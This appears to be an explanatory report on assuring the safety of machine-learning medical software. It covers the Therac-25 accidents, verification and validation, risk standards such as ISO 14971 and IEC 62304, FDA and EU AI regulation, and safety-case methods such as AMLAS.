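# Assuring the safety of medical AI from specification to deployment

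## What assurance means when software learns from data

Assurance is planned work that produces justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In medicine, the system might be an infusion pump or a radiotherapy machine, but increasingly it is a program that has learned from scans or patient records to mark a possible tumour, warn of sepsis or suggest a dose. Engineers have decades of practice with the older kind of medical software. They list its hazards (possible sources of harm, meaning injury or damage), write requirements that keep each hazard under control, build to those requirements, and keep records of the tests. This routine is harder to follow with machine learning, because much of a learned program's behaviour comes from data and nobody wrote it down beforehand.

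Assurance applies to a stated use because the same program could be acceptably safe for sorting a radiologist's reading list and dangerous as the only reader of the same scans. Every medical device has an intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, which patients it is used on, who uses it and in what setting.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files. Much of their account concerns the practices of the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

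AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to stop unsafe operation. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this. One programmer had written it over several years, partly from code for an older model, and it had very little documentation. AECL mostly tested the assembled machine and did little testing of the software's separate parts. Its quality manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned this, the figure turned out to be hours of use.

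AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. AECL left out programming errors, assuming that testing had already reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

More testing of the finished machine might well not have helped. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that the software accidents happened only when an operator acted within a very narrow window of time, and that these machines had run for thousands of hours without accident. The Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but its hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, kept it from injuring anyone. The Therac-25's radiation sensors saturated under the concentrated beam and showed a low dose, so the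 machine could not detect the overdose. After the second accident AECL blamed a switch, modified it, and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

Leveson and Turner concluded that manufacturers should test software piece by piece as well as in the whole machine, include it in the hazard analysis, and make sure no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They also reported a proposal that an independent panel analyse the safety of any new type of accelerator before hospitals use it. After the accidents, the FDA extended its procedures to cover software. Its later guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), likewise states that testing is necessary, but that most software is too complex to test exhaustively, so developers also need inspections, analyses and a controlled process.

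Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) argued in *The Therac-25* that the case was unusual because it involved coding errors. Nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, Leveson wrote, yet nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. This complaint bears directly on machine learning.

### The V-model and one dose limit

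Engineers often draw the development process as a letter V. They work down the left arm from what users need to finer and finer detail, and build the smallest units at the bottom. They then test their way up the right arm, starting with those units and finishing with the whole device in its users' hands. Each level on the left has a matching check on the right, which the team defines on the way down, before there is anything to test. Whenever a check fails, the team goes back a step. *Building low-cost simulators for invasive ultrasound-guided procedures using the V-model* describes a small medical project that followed this process.

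One example is a pump with a button that lets a patient in pain request a dose of morphine. The figures below are invented, but the features are ordinary. *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020), a specification for a pump of this type, covers requests that come too soon as well as soft and hard limits on each drug.

| Level | What engineers write on the way down | What they check on the way up |
|---|---|---|
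| User needs | Patients can relieve their own pain and cannot overdose by pressing the button | Nurses and patients use the finished pump in realistic conditions |
| Requirements | The pump delivers at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes | Testers press the button for hours and measure what comes out |
| Architecture | A dose counter must give permission before the motor runs | Testers connect the two parts and see what happens when the counter stops responding |
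| Units | One function adds up the doses of the last 60 minutes | Testers feed it totals just under, at and just over 10 mg |

The checks in the lower three rows are verification, which tests whether a product meets its written requirements. The check in the top row is validation, which tests whether the product serves its intended use in the hands of its users. If 10 mg an hour is too much for a frail patient, a pump can pass verification by meeting its requirement but fail validation because it does harm. The main standard for the life cycle of medical software, IEC 62304, does not cover validation of the finished device, which is left to other standards, as RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* notes. Machine learning researchers use "validation" to mean tuning a model's settings on held-out data, so a model they describe as validated may never have been used with a patient. *Risk-based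 evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* warns about this difference in meaning.

Traceability means recorded links from each hazard to a requirement, to the design, to the test and to the result. For the pump, the chain starts at "overdose", runs through the 10 mg limit and the dose counter, and ends at a dated test report. If the maker later replaces the one-hour limit with a four-hour limit, the links show which parts to alter and which tests to repeat. The FDA examined 242 product recalls from 1992 to 1998 that it attributed to software failures, and found that 192 involved a defect introduced by a change after the first release.

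A controlled transformation turns one development artefact into another, with recorded inputs and tools and a check that the step preserves the required properties. Compiling source code is a common example. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* describes a more ambitious one. The researchers translated an FDA reference model of a patient-controlled pump into timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. They checked the resulting model against the FDA's generic safety requirements, one of which forbids normal doses while the pump is in alarm, before automatically generating code from it. The code is as safe as the model only if code generation preserves the properties they checked, which engineers can state exactly.

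Requirements engineers have a compact way to write down what all this is supposed to establish. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is the requirement, a property people want in the world. S is the specification, or what the machine must do, and D is the assumptions about its surroundings. The formula means that if D and S both hold, R follows. For the pump, R is that no patient receives more than 10 mg in an hour, and S is that the motor stops when the counter reaches 10. D includes the assumption that the syringe holds the concentration on its label. If a nurse loads a syringe of double strength, S still holds, but D is false and R fails.

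### Where learning from data breaks the pattern

Now let R be "the program marks scans that show a tumour". Nobody can write S. A radiologist can list signs, such as an irregular edge, but no list of rules separates all tumours from everything that resembles one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) makes the same argument about cars that recognise pedestrians. The safety standard for road vehicles assumes, on the left arm of the V, that engineers have fully specified each component. Human categories like "pedestrian" seem hard to specify fully, since people define them partly by rules and partly by examples. The paper recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification rather than keeping such functions out of cars. It also recommends keeping partial specifications where possible, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. A medical equivalent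 would be that a lung nodule has to lie inside the lung.

Data fills the gap. Each labelled scan in the training set is a small piece of specification, giving the correct output for one input. Together, the scans make a poor specification. The set is always incomplete, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adds that even a representative set may contain too few of the dangerous cases, because those are often rare. A model can also learn incidental details of the training set. The assumptions in D about which scanners and patients the program will be used with are now implicit in the choice of data, so a reviewer can't read them in a document.

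Salay and colleagues point out that a team can still write detailed requirements for the data, check the collected data against them, and use coverage (how much of the range of expected cases the data include) as a substitute for completeness. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, likewise want to split training into requirement, design and verification, though they list the lack of requirements and design specifications among the field's open problems. Data needs more care than older projects often gave it. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which didn't involve machine learning. The security company had validated its code months earlier, then sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, some of them in hospitals.

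The AI Clinician, from Imperial College London, uses 48 features of the electronic record to recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, in four-hour steps. Some of the fluid a patient loses never enters that record, so the system could advise more fluid for someone any bedside clinician can see is already waterlogged, even if its code has no errors. The developers could not fully specify good sepsis treatment, partly because clinicians disagree about it and practice keeps changing. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, contrast the system with pumps and pacemakers, whose critical functions engineers have defined tightly.

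Training also differs from compiling. A compiler starts from source code with a definite meaning and aims to preserve it, so a check can compare the two. Training starts from examples and produces behaviour for inputs that were not among them, so there is no earlier meaning for the new behaviour to match. Agreement with the training set proves little, since the training process was built to produce exactly that. Nor does the step reliably repeat. According to Salay and colleagues, training the same kind of model twice on the same data can give different results, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) sets this randomness against the predictability and traceability that safety-critical projects require. (Converting a finished model into the form that runs in the clinic is closer to compiling, because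 there the trained model gives engineers something definite to compare with.)

When the pump gives 11 mg, something is broken and an engineer can look for the defect, but a tumour detector that misses one tumour in ten may be working as well as its developers expected. According to Salay and colleagues, designers have to assume that a learned component will sometimes fail, and even the estimate of how often carries only a statistical guarantee. They propose adding protection around the model, which does much the same job as the Therac-20's interlocks. This can be a second model trained on different data, so that disagreement raises a warning, or a fixed envelope of safe actions from which the model may choose.

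Shaw reports the safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and not rigorous, but also argues that specifications were never complete in the first place. In one old case, a chemical reactor's computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean valve settings, and the reactor overheated. The difference between machine learning and conventional software is therefore partly one of degree. But after the reactor accident someone could find the ambiguous phrase and rewrite it, whereas a learned model contains no such phrase. If Leveson is right that most software accidents begin in the requirements, machine learning adds to the problems in what was already the weakest part of the process.

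The upper stages of the V-model still apply better than the lower ones when software learns from data. A team can still state what the device is for, trace that statement to hazards, and test the finished device with its users. Habli and colleagues think testing with users becomes unavoidable, because if a clinician decides whether to follow the program's advice, the team must assure the clinician and the program together.

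### How often a positive result is right

Because some errors are certain, the requirements for a learned component usually take the form of rates. Three of them come up constantly:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test marks positive.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it marks negative.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive results that are right.

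The first two describe how the program handles sick and healthy people separately. The third also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its developers test it on 1,000 scans, half of which show the disease. It flags as diseased 450 of the 500 scans that show the disease and 50 of the 500 healthy ones. Of its 500 positive results, 450, or 90%, are correct.

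Now suppose a screening clinic uses the same program, unchanged, on 1,000 people, 1% of whom are ill. It finds 9 of the 10 sick people but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so 9 of its 108 positive results, or about 8%, are correct. For even half of its positive results in this clinic to be correct at the same sensitivity, the program would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

Developers reasonably test on sets that are half diseased, since a set with 1% prevalence needs 10,000 scans to include 100 sick patients. But a screening clinic can learn very little about its own positive results from the 90% measured on such a set. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because at 1% prevalence a program that called everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time. Whether 9 early diagnoses justify 99 false alarms is a question for validation, and the answer depends on whether a positive result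 leads to a second look at the image or to a biopsy. The arithmetic also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic, but different scanners or milder cases can easily change them.

### The evidence and the claims it can support

If no one can check a learned program against a full specification, confidence in it has to come from several kinds of evidence, some of it gathered after release. Tazbaz and Nicol's *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, written for the FDA, maps the traditional software life cycle onto AI, with phases for collecting data, building the model and monitoring it in operation. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) also treats monitoring as essential, because patients, practice and the tool's own effect on the clinic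 can all change.

The table below lists different kinds of claims, and strong support for one doesn't carry over to another. For example, a model's answer can still be wrong even if a mathematical proof shows that small changes in the image never flip it.

| Evidence | The most it could show |
|---|---|
| Compliance with standards and regulations | The maker followed a recognised process and met the legal conditions for sale |
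| Safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence | The maker has a reasoned, checkable answer to each hazard it identified |
| Mathematical proof | A stated property holds for every input within stated limits |
| Statistical bound | The error rate is below a given figure, at a given confidence, for patients like those in the sample |
| Engineering experiments | The model in the clinic behaves like the one the developers tested |
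| Pre-clinical tests | The system performs acceptably on chosen cases, with no patient at risk |
| Audits | The records exist and bear out what the maker claims |
| Silent trials, which hide the output from the people giving care | The system is accurate on live data from a particular hospital |
| Clinical trials | Care with the system is better, or no worse, than care without it |
| Observation after release | Performance has held up so far, in the places that measure it |

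## What standards and regulators ask for

Makers of medical software work under laws that determine whether a device may be sold and standards that describe how to do the work. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and officials write most of the standards through two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Cepeda-Zapata, Janjua and colleagues point out in *Addressing the AI-enabled Medical Device Software Development Life Cycle* that standards are not mandatory in this sector, but that a maker can use a recognised one to establish a presumption of compliance with the law. Few makers would want to show compliance without one, so in practice the main standards are hard to avoid.

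The two most important standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the software life cycle, predate the current use of machine learning in clinics. Most of the newer documents supplement them.

### ISO 14971: from hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The standard places a step between the hazard and the harm, called the hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard.

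For example, a hypothetical program reads chest X-rays and moves any that seem to show a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. The hazard is a missed collapsed lung. A hazardous situation arises when the patient's scan then waits unread behind the others. Harm occurs if the patient gets worse during the wait. If a doctor at the bedside spots the problem within minutes, the miss doesn't become a hazardous situation.

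Risk managers often split the probability of harm to match:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year. Of these, 500 show a collapsed lung, and the program misses 50, which go to the back of the queue. P1 is 50 in 100,000. If one in ten of those patients deteriorates seriously while waiting, P2 is 0.1, and the hospital can expect 5 serious injuries a year.

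The maker compares this estimate with criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote beforehand. If the risk is too high, it has to consider controls in a set order of preference: a safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A better model that missed only 25 patients would halve P1. A rule that moves every scan still unread after an hour to the front of the queue would not change P1 but might cut P2 to one in fifty, which would bring the expected injuries down to 1 a year. A warning in the manual not to rely on the queue comes last, because it works only if radiologists read and remember it.

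Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The maker has to judge the residual risks both individually and together. It also has to check whether the controls create new risks. For example, the one-hour rule could delay scans that the program flagged correctly. If a residual risk is too high and no further control is practicable, the maker may argue that the benefit outweighs it, for example because 450 other patients reach a radiologist sooner. Risk management continues after release, and the maker has to revisit its analysis if hospitals report more misses than it estimated.

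ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could both conform to the standard even if one accepts a risk of one serious injury a year and the other rejects it.

### IEC 62304: how much rigour the software needs

IEC 62304 ties the amount of development work to the worst harm the software could contribute to. Since a 2015 amendment, makers have set the software's safety class after taking into account any risk controls outside it.

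| Class | What could happen if the software fails | Development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or none with an unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, coding, testing of the whole software, release |
| B | Injury that is not serious | The same, plus an architecture, checks on each unit and tests of how the units fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design for each unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

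When a maker sets the software's safety class, it must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. A coding error is present from the start and causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. Engineers have no agreed way to estimate how likely that is, although they can measure how fast a part such as a motor wears out. The rule prevents the kind of reasoning AECL used for the Therac-25, where a tiny, unjustified probability made a fatal error look negligible.

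This rule serves only to set the class, a limit that manufacturers tend to overlook, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation. The limit matters more with machine learning, because developers can measure how often a learned model is wrong. The collapsed-lung program belongs in class C on the assumption that it will miss a collapsed lung, but its risk estimate under ISO 14971 should still use the measured figure of 50 misses in 500.

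Controls can lower the class only if they are outside the software, such as hardware, a separate program or a clinical procedure. The mechanical interlocks on the Therac-20 would have counted. The one-hour rule would count if a separate system enforced it, but not if the program that reads the X-rays did.

Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues summarise development as eight activities. The maker plans the work, analyses the requirements, designs the architecture and then the details, writes and checks each unit, joins the units and tests them together, tests the whole system, and releases it. These activities match the levels of the V-model, but makers may work through them in sequence, in repeated cycles or by agile methods. Before release, the maker must complete the planned verification, list known defects, show that none creates an unacceptable risk, and record which version it is releasing and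 how it built that version.

Four more processes run alongside development or after it: maintenance, software risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. In configuration management, the maker gives every item, including bought or downloaded components, an identity and a version, and lets nobody change an item without approval. The maker must also be able to look up each item's history. Without this, accident investigators can't be sure which software was running.

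Problem resolution starts with a written report. The maker investigates the cause, works out whether the problem affects safety, tells those who need to know, makes any correction through change control, and verifies that the correction worked. The maker also looks for trends across reports, which are often the most informative part for a learned model. Twenty missed tumours on scans from the same type of scanner would mean something has changed, but a single miss may be within the error rate the developers expected, and retraining the model on that one scan could make it worse elsewhere.

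IEC (2006) excludes validation and final release of the medical device, even when the device consists entirely of software. Its release activity concerns the software version, not the product. A company could therefore conform to every clause with a sepsis alarm that no nurse has ever tried. Product-level standards cover these later stages, including IEC 82304-1 for health software sold as a product and IEC 60601-1 for electrical equipment.

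### What committees have added for machine learning

Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues compared IEC 62304 with ISO/IEC 5338, a general standard for the life cycle of AI systems. Both derive from the same software standard, so the researchers matched many clauses by number and the rest by keyword. They found no counterpart in IEC 62304 for three AI-specific processes: data engineering, knowledge acquisition and continuous validation. A competent team would do some of this work without being required to, but an assessor using IEC 62304 alone would have no clause under which to ask about the training data.

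**Risk.** The most direct addition is ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2026) published in June as guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It goes through the requirements of ISO 14971 clause by clause without changing them. The final draft, ISO (2025), requires developers to set acceptance criteria at the start, when they choose the model and the learning algorithm. Developers who set the criteria after seeing the results could choose ones their model already meets. The draft also requires separate data for training and testing.

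NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and consulting organisation, rates a table of hazards as the most useful part of the document it reviews. The table's 15 rows cover problems such as poor data, overfitting (learning the quirks of the training set), bias and overtrust. Each row lists a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, the resulting hazardous situation, the harm and possible controls. As a hypothetical example, a row on overtrust might describe radiologists who stop checking a program's negative results because it is nearly always right. They miss a cancer, and treatment starts months late. A possible control is to make radiologists record their own reading before the program shows its answer.

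The specification separates three ways of changing a model after release, each with different consequences for risk management. The maker can improve the concept behind the model, retrain it to give it new parameters, or let it learn continuously from patient data. A retrained model can be tested before anyone uses it, whereas a model that learns continuously may come to behave differently from the version that was tested. According to NSF, where performance after release affects safety, the risk management plan now has to define what triggers retraining, when to go back to the previous version and how often to check for drift, which is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters a model's inputs or its accuracy. The plan also has to cover versions of the model, the training data and the test data.

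The published specification excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky", since such models are also machine learning models trained on data, which is how the specification defines its subject. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a language model that can only answer "urgent" or "not urgent", or a generative network that removes noise from a scan before a conventional classifier processes it. Manufacturers have to decide for themselves and justify their decision. The FDA has no settled approach for them to follow, and did not publish a discussion paper on generative devices for comment until August 2026.

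IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621), published in March 2026, covers the data life cycle: requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning and decommissioning. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which lapses after four years unless something replaces it. The maker must write down which features the data needs to contain (such as the sizes and locations of lesions), how much data would cover the intended use, and how to assess bias. The maker then checks each dataset against acceptance criteria and keeps the data for formal verification separate from the data for training and tuning. If a dataset fails, the maker must find out whether the fault lies in the data, the process for improving it, or the requirements.

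This is close to what Salay and colleagues recommended for cars, where written requirements for the data partly make up for the missing specification of the model. The document also uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data collected earlier without adequate records of how, which would include the data in many hospital archives.

How demanding these requirements are depends on the manufacturer. IEC PAS 63621 lists 17 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness, but the manufacturer selects the relevant ones, sets the criteria and explains the choice. The document defines data quality as the ability of the data to meet the manufacturer's requirements, so data can count as high quality simply because those requirements are undemanding.

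A third document, IEC 63450, deals with testing and is still a draft. According to BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, a page from the British standards body, it covers the tests a learned component needs beyond those in IEC 62304. The draft applies to locked models, whose parameters change only when the manufacturer releases a new version, and to models that learn under the manufacturer's control. An annex deals with models that keep learning in the field. The draft had reached the voting stage by the summer of 2026, and the German committee took public comments on it from 24 July to 24 September, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

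**Software life cycle.** IEC 62304 is due for a second edition, but not soon. The committee withdrew an earlier attempt around the turn of 2022. Its 2025 draft, which replaces the three classes with two levels of process rigour, drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group would next issue a second committee draft. The institute expects no final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. Some vendors' websites wrongly give August 2026 as the publication date. Members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers keep the old distinction between classes B and C inside the higher level, so the practical change could be smaller than the draft suggests.

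The new edition would include AI by name but leave out the issues most specific to it. The draft scope, as given in BSI's *Medical device software*, covers health software with machine learning but excludes data quality, validation of the "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software, and validation of the final product. A note states that training data has its own life cycle and refers users to other sources. Makers will therefore have to assemble their case from several documents for years to come, and the older documents are far more settled than the newer ones.

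### The FDA's draft guidance

American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Developers should use data that represents the intended patients, keep training and test sets independent, and test under clinically relevant conditions. They should also assess how well the clinician and the program perform together, give users clear information, and monitor models after release. The principles are brief statements of aim and include no methods or figures.

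In January 2025, the FDA issued a 67-page draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices through their whole life, from design to use. It sets out what a maker should put in an application to sell such a device. The agency had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices by then (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*), so the draft could draw on what reviewers had learned from them.

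The FDA asks makers where they got their data, how experts labelled it, and how well it matches the device's intended patients. Makers should also explain how they kept the test data independent of the development data. The draft tells them not to use the word "validation" for tuning a model. They should report performance for relevant groups of patients as well as overall, with a measure of uncertainty, because a device with 90% sensitivity overall can have 95% in one group and 70% in another. Where the result depends on the user, makers should provide evidence of how people perform with the device.

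Transparency means telling users the program's inputs and outputs, how well it performed and on whom, and its known limits. The draft suggests a "model card", a short standard summary of these facts, as one way to do this. It also recommends that makers describe how they will watch for changes in performance after release. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, interprets this as a move towards continuous accountability, with drift as one of the main things for makers to detect. Separate final guidance already covers predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out listed changes without a new application.

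This document is still a draft, and even final FDA guidance is not binding. An earlier list of the agency's priorities put it in the second tier. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had moved it to the top tier for fiscal year 2027. The agency had not published a final version by early December. A maker preparing an application can treat the draft as a good indication of what reviewers are likely to ask, but can't hold the agency to it.

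### European law

The European Union regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulation, and tests on samples such as blood under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the maker's quality system and technical file before sale.

The AI Act of 2024 adds further requirements. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data governance, documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health, so a program that discriminates against a group of patients can breach it even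 if the maker's safety file is in order.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, changed how the AI Act and medical device law combine. A maker can include the AI Act's quality system requirements in the quality system it already runs under device law. The amendment also removed AI whose only purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance from the definition of "safety component". It lets the European Commission limit specific duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection.

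The European Union said it made the amendment partly because the standards that makers need in order to comply were late. The law firm CMS gives the new dates for high-risk duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the clause with the Commission's deadline.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and notified bodies designated under device law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months |
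| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate duties it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for standalone systems that the AI Act lists by use |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

The last date for medical devices is a year later than in the original Act. The 18-month period for notified bodies ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act. If too few have one by then, makers could face a queue.

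The parallel duties under the AI Act and device law may not last. According to MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, the European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements inside device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel duties and prevailed. The Commission had already proposed a revision of device law in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the revision would make the device rules the main framework. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would then write AI requirements into those rules, taking the AI Act into account. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

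MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a second route to conformity adds no meaningful check for patients. A maker of software that looks for cancer in tissue samples already has to show clinical validity, manage safety through the product's life and monitor it after sale. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking devices out of the AI Act. Both organisations have commercial interests, since manufacturers pay for assessments and testing organisations sell them. MedTech Europe has a good point about risk management, where the duties overlap heavily, but its argument is weaker on data because the device regulations have no specific rules on training data. If the AI Act's data governance rules stopped applying directly, patients' protection would depend on how faithfully the Commission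 rewrote them.

### How much conformity is worth

Conforming to a standard shows that a manufacturer did certain work and recorded it. The argument that this work reduces harm rests mainly on accidents it would probably have prevented. The Therac-25 is the obvious example, since a company following ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 would have had to include programming errors in its hazard analysis, document the software and verify that each correction worked.

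The FDA's old figures on product recalls also suggest that conforming to standards helps, because most of the software defects came from changes after the first release, and change control exists to catch those. But the figures don't measure how many defects a conforming maker avoids. A direct test would compare injury rates between devices from conforming and non-conforming makers, but few makers are non-conforming because regulators expect conformity or something equivalent.

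Critics reply that a maker can do all the required work and still hold its product to too low a standard. NSF makes this objection to ISO/TS 24971-2, which lists sample size, label reliability and limits for detecting drift as concerns but discusses none of them in depth. NSF warns that a risk file could cite the specification at every clause and still not survive serious scrutiny.

ISO/TS 24971-2 sets no minimum sample size, so an assessor may well object to a small test but cannot cite a required number. Suppose two companies each report a sensitivity of 90%. One company's program found 45 of 50 patients with the disease, and the other's found 900 of 1,000. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 79% to 96%, and the second with about 88% to 92%. The first program could be missing one in five patients with the disease. Both companies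 can still write a plan, give reasons for their sample, keep the test data separate and file the report.

Records can also differ from the work they describe. The Johner Institute says that developers get specifications they can't use because the chapter on requirements in IEC 62304 is muddled. It reports that even some large corporations write two versions, one for the auditors and one for the developers. The auditors at those companies approve a document that the developers don't work from.

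It is reasonable to leave the numbers out, because a program that only reorders a queue can tolerate more misses than one that replaces the second reader of a mammogram, and no single threshold would suit both. NSF accepts that the omission is arguably right for a document of this kind, and IEC likewise leaves requirements for particular devices and types of image to other documents. But somebody still has to set the numbers, either in a standard for that type of device or when a regulator reviews the application. Otherwise the maker chooses its own pass mark, and a hospital that wants to know how much a certificate shows has to ask what the pass mark was and how many patients were in the test.

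## Safety cases: linking hazards, requirements and evidence

The standards leave most pass marks to the manufacturer, so outsiders need a way to check why it chose them. The reasons usually go in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers should maintain them from the start of development until they retire the system. In England, NHS standards require a clinical safety case for health software. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) gives the FDA's rules on infusion pumps as another example.

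A risk file under ISO 14971 contains many of the same facts as a safety case. The safety case adds the reasoning that connects them, such as why 1,000 test scans are enough or why a nurse would notice a wrong dose. Habli and colleagues quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing the argument down also exposes assumptions the developers had left unstated.

### The parts and how engineers draw them

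The table below breaks up a safety case for the hypothetical program that moves suspected collapsed lungs to the front of the X-ray queue.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program is acceptably safe for reordering the chest X-ray queue at one hospital |
| Context | Adult patients, two named types of scanner, and a radiologist who eventually reads every scan |
| Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard in the hazard log |
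| Justification | Radiologists and safety engineers compiled the log together |
| Sub-claim | A missed collapsed lung rarely leads to serious injury |
| Assumption | Radiologists have time to read the scans that the one-hour rule moves forward |
| Evidence | A test in which the program found 450 of 500 collapsed lungs, and records of waiting times |

Goal Structuring Notation is a standard way to draw safety arguments. Claims are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and pieces of evidence are circles. Context, assumptions and justifications appear to the side. Arrows lead down from the main claim through strategies and sub-claims until every branch ends in evidence. A diamond under a box marks a branch that nobody has developed yet.

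The drawing makes a missing branch easy to spot, but it is much less help in spotting weak evidence. A circle labelled "test report" looks the same whether the test had 50 patients or 1,000. The notation therefore has a small black square, which authors put on a link to show that they give a separate argument for trusting that link.

Many teams start from a pattern, an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a reused argument can be dangerous in a system it doesn't suit.

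### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the safety case for a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, and the six completed arguments make up the safety case.

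| Stage | What it produces | What can send developers back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Clinical use reveals a hazard that nobody had listed |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | The model's outputs turn out to have a new way of causing harm, which reopens the system's hazard analysis |
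| 3. Data | Written requirements for the data, three datasets and a log of how the team made them | The data lack cases that a requirement covers, so the team must fill the gap or justify it |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | No candidate model passes, so the team returns to the data or the requirements |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have never seen, and a record of how the team kept it from them | The model fails under some conditions, which can reopen any of stages 2 to 4 |
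| 6. Deployment | A component installed in the real system, with test results | The hospital's equipment differs from what the developers assumed |

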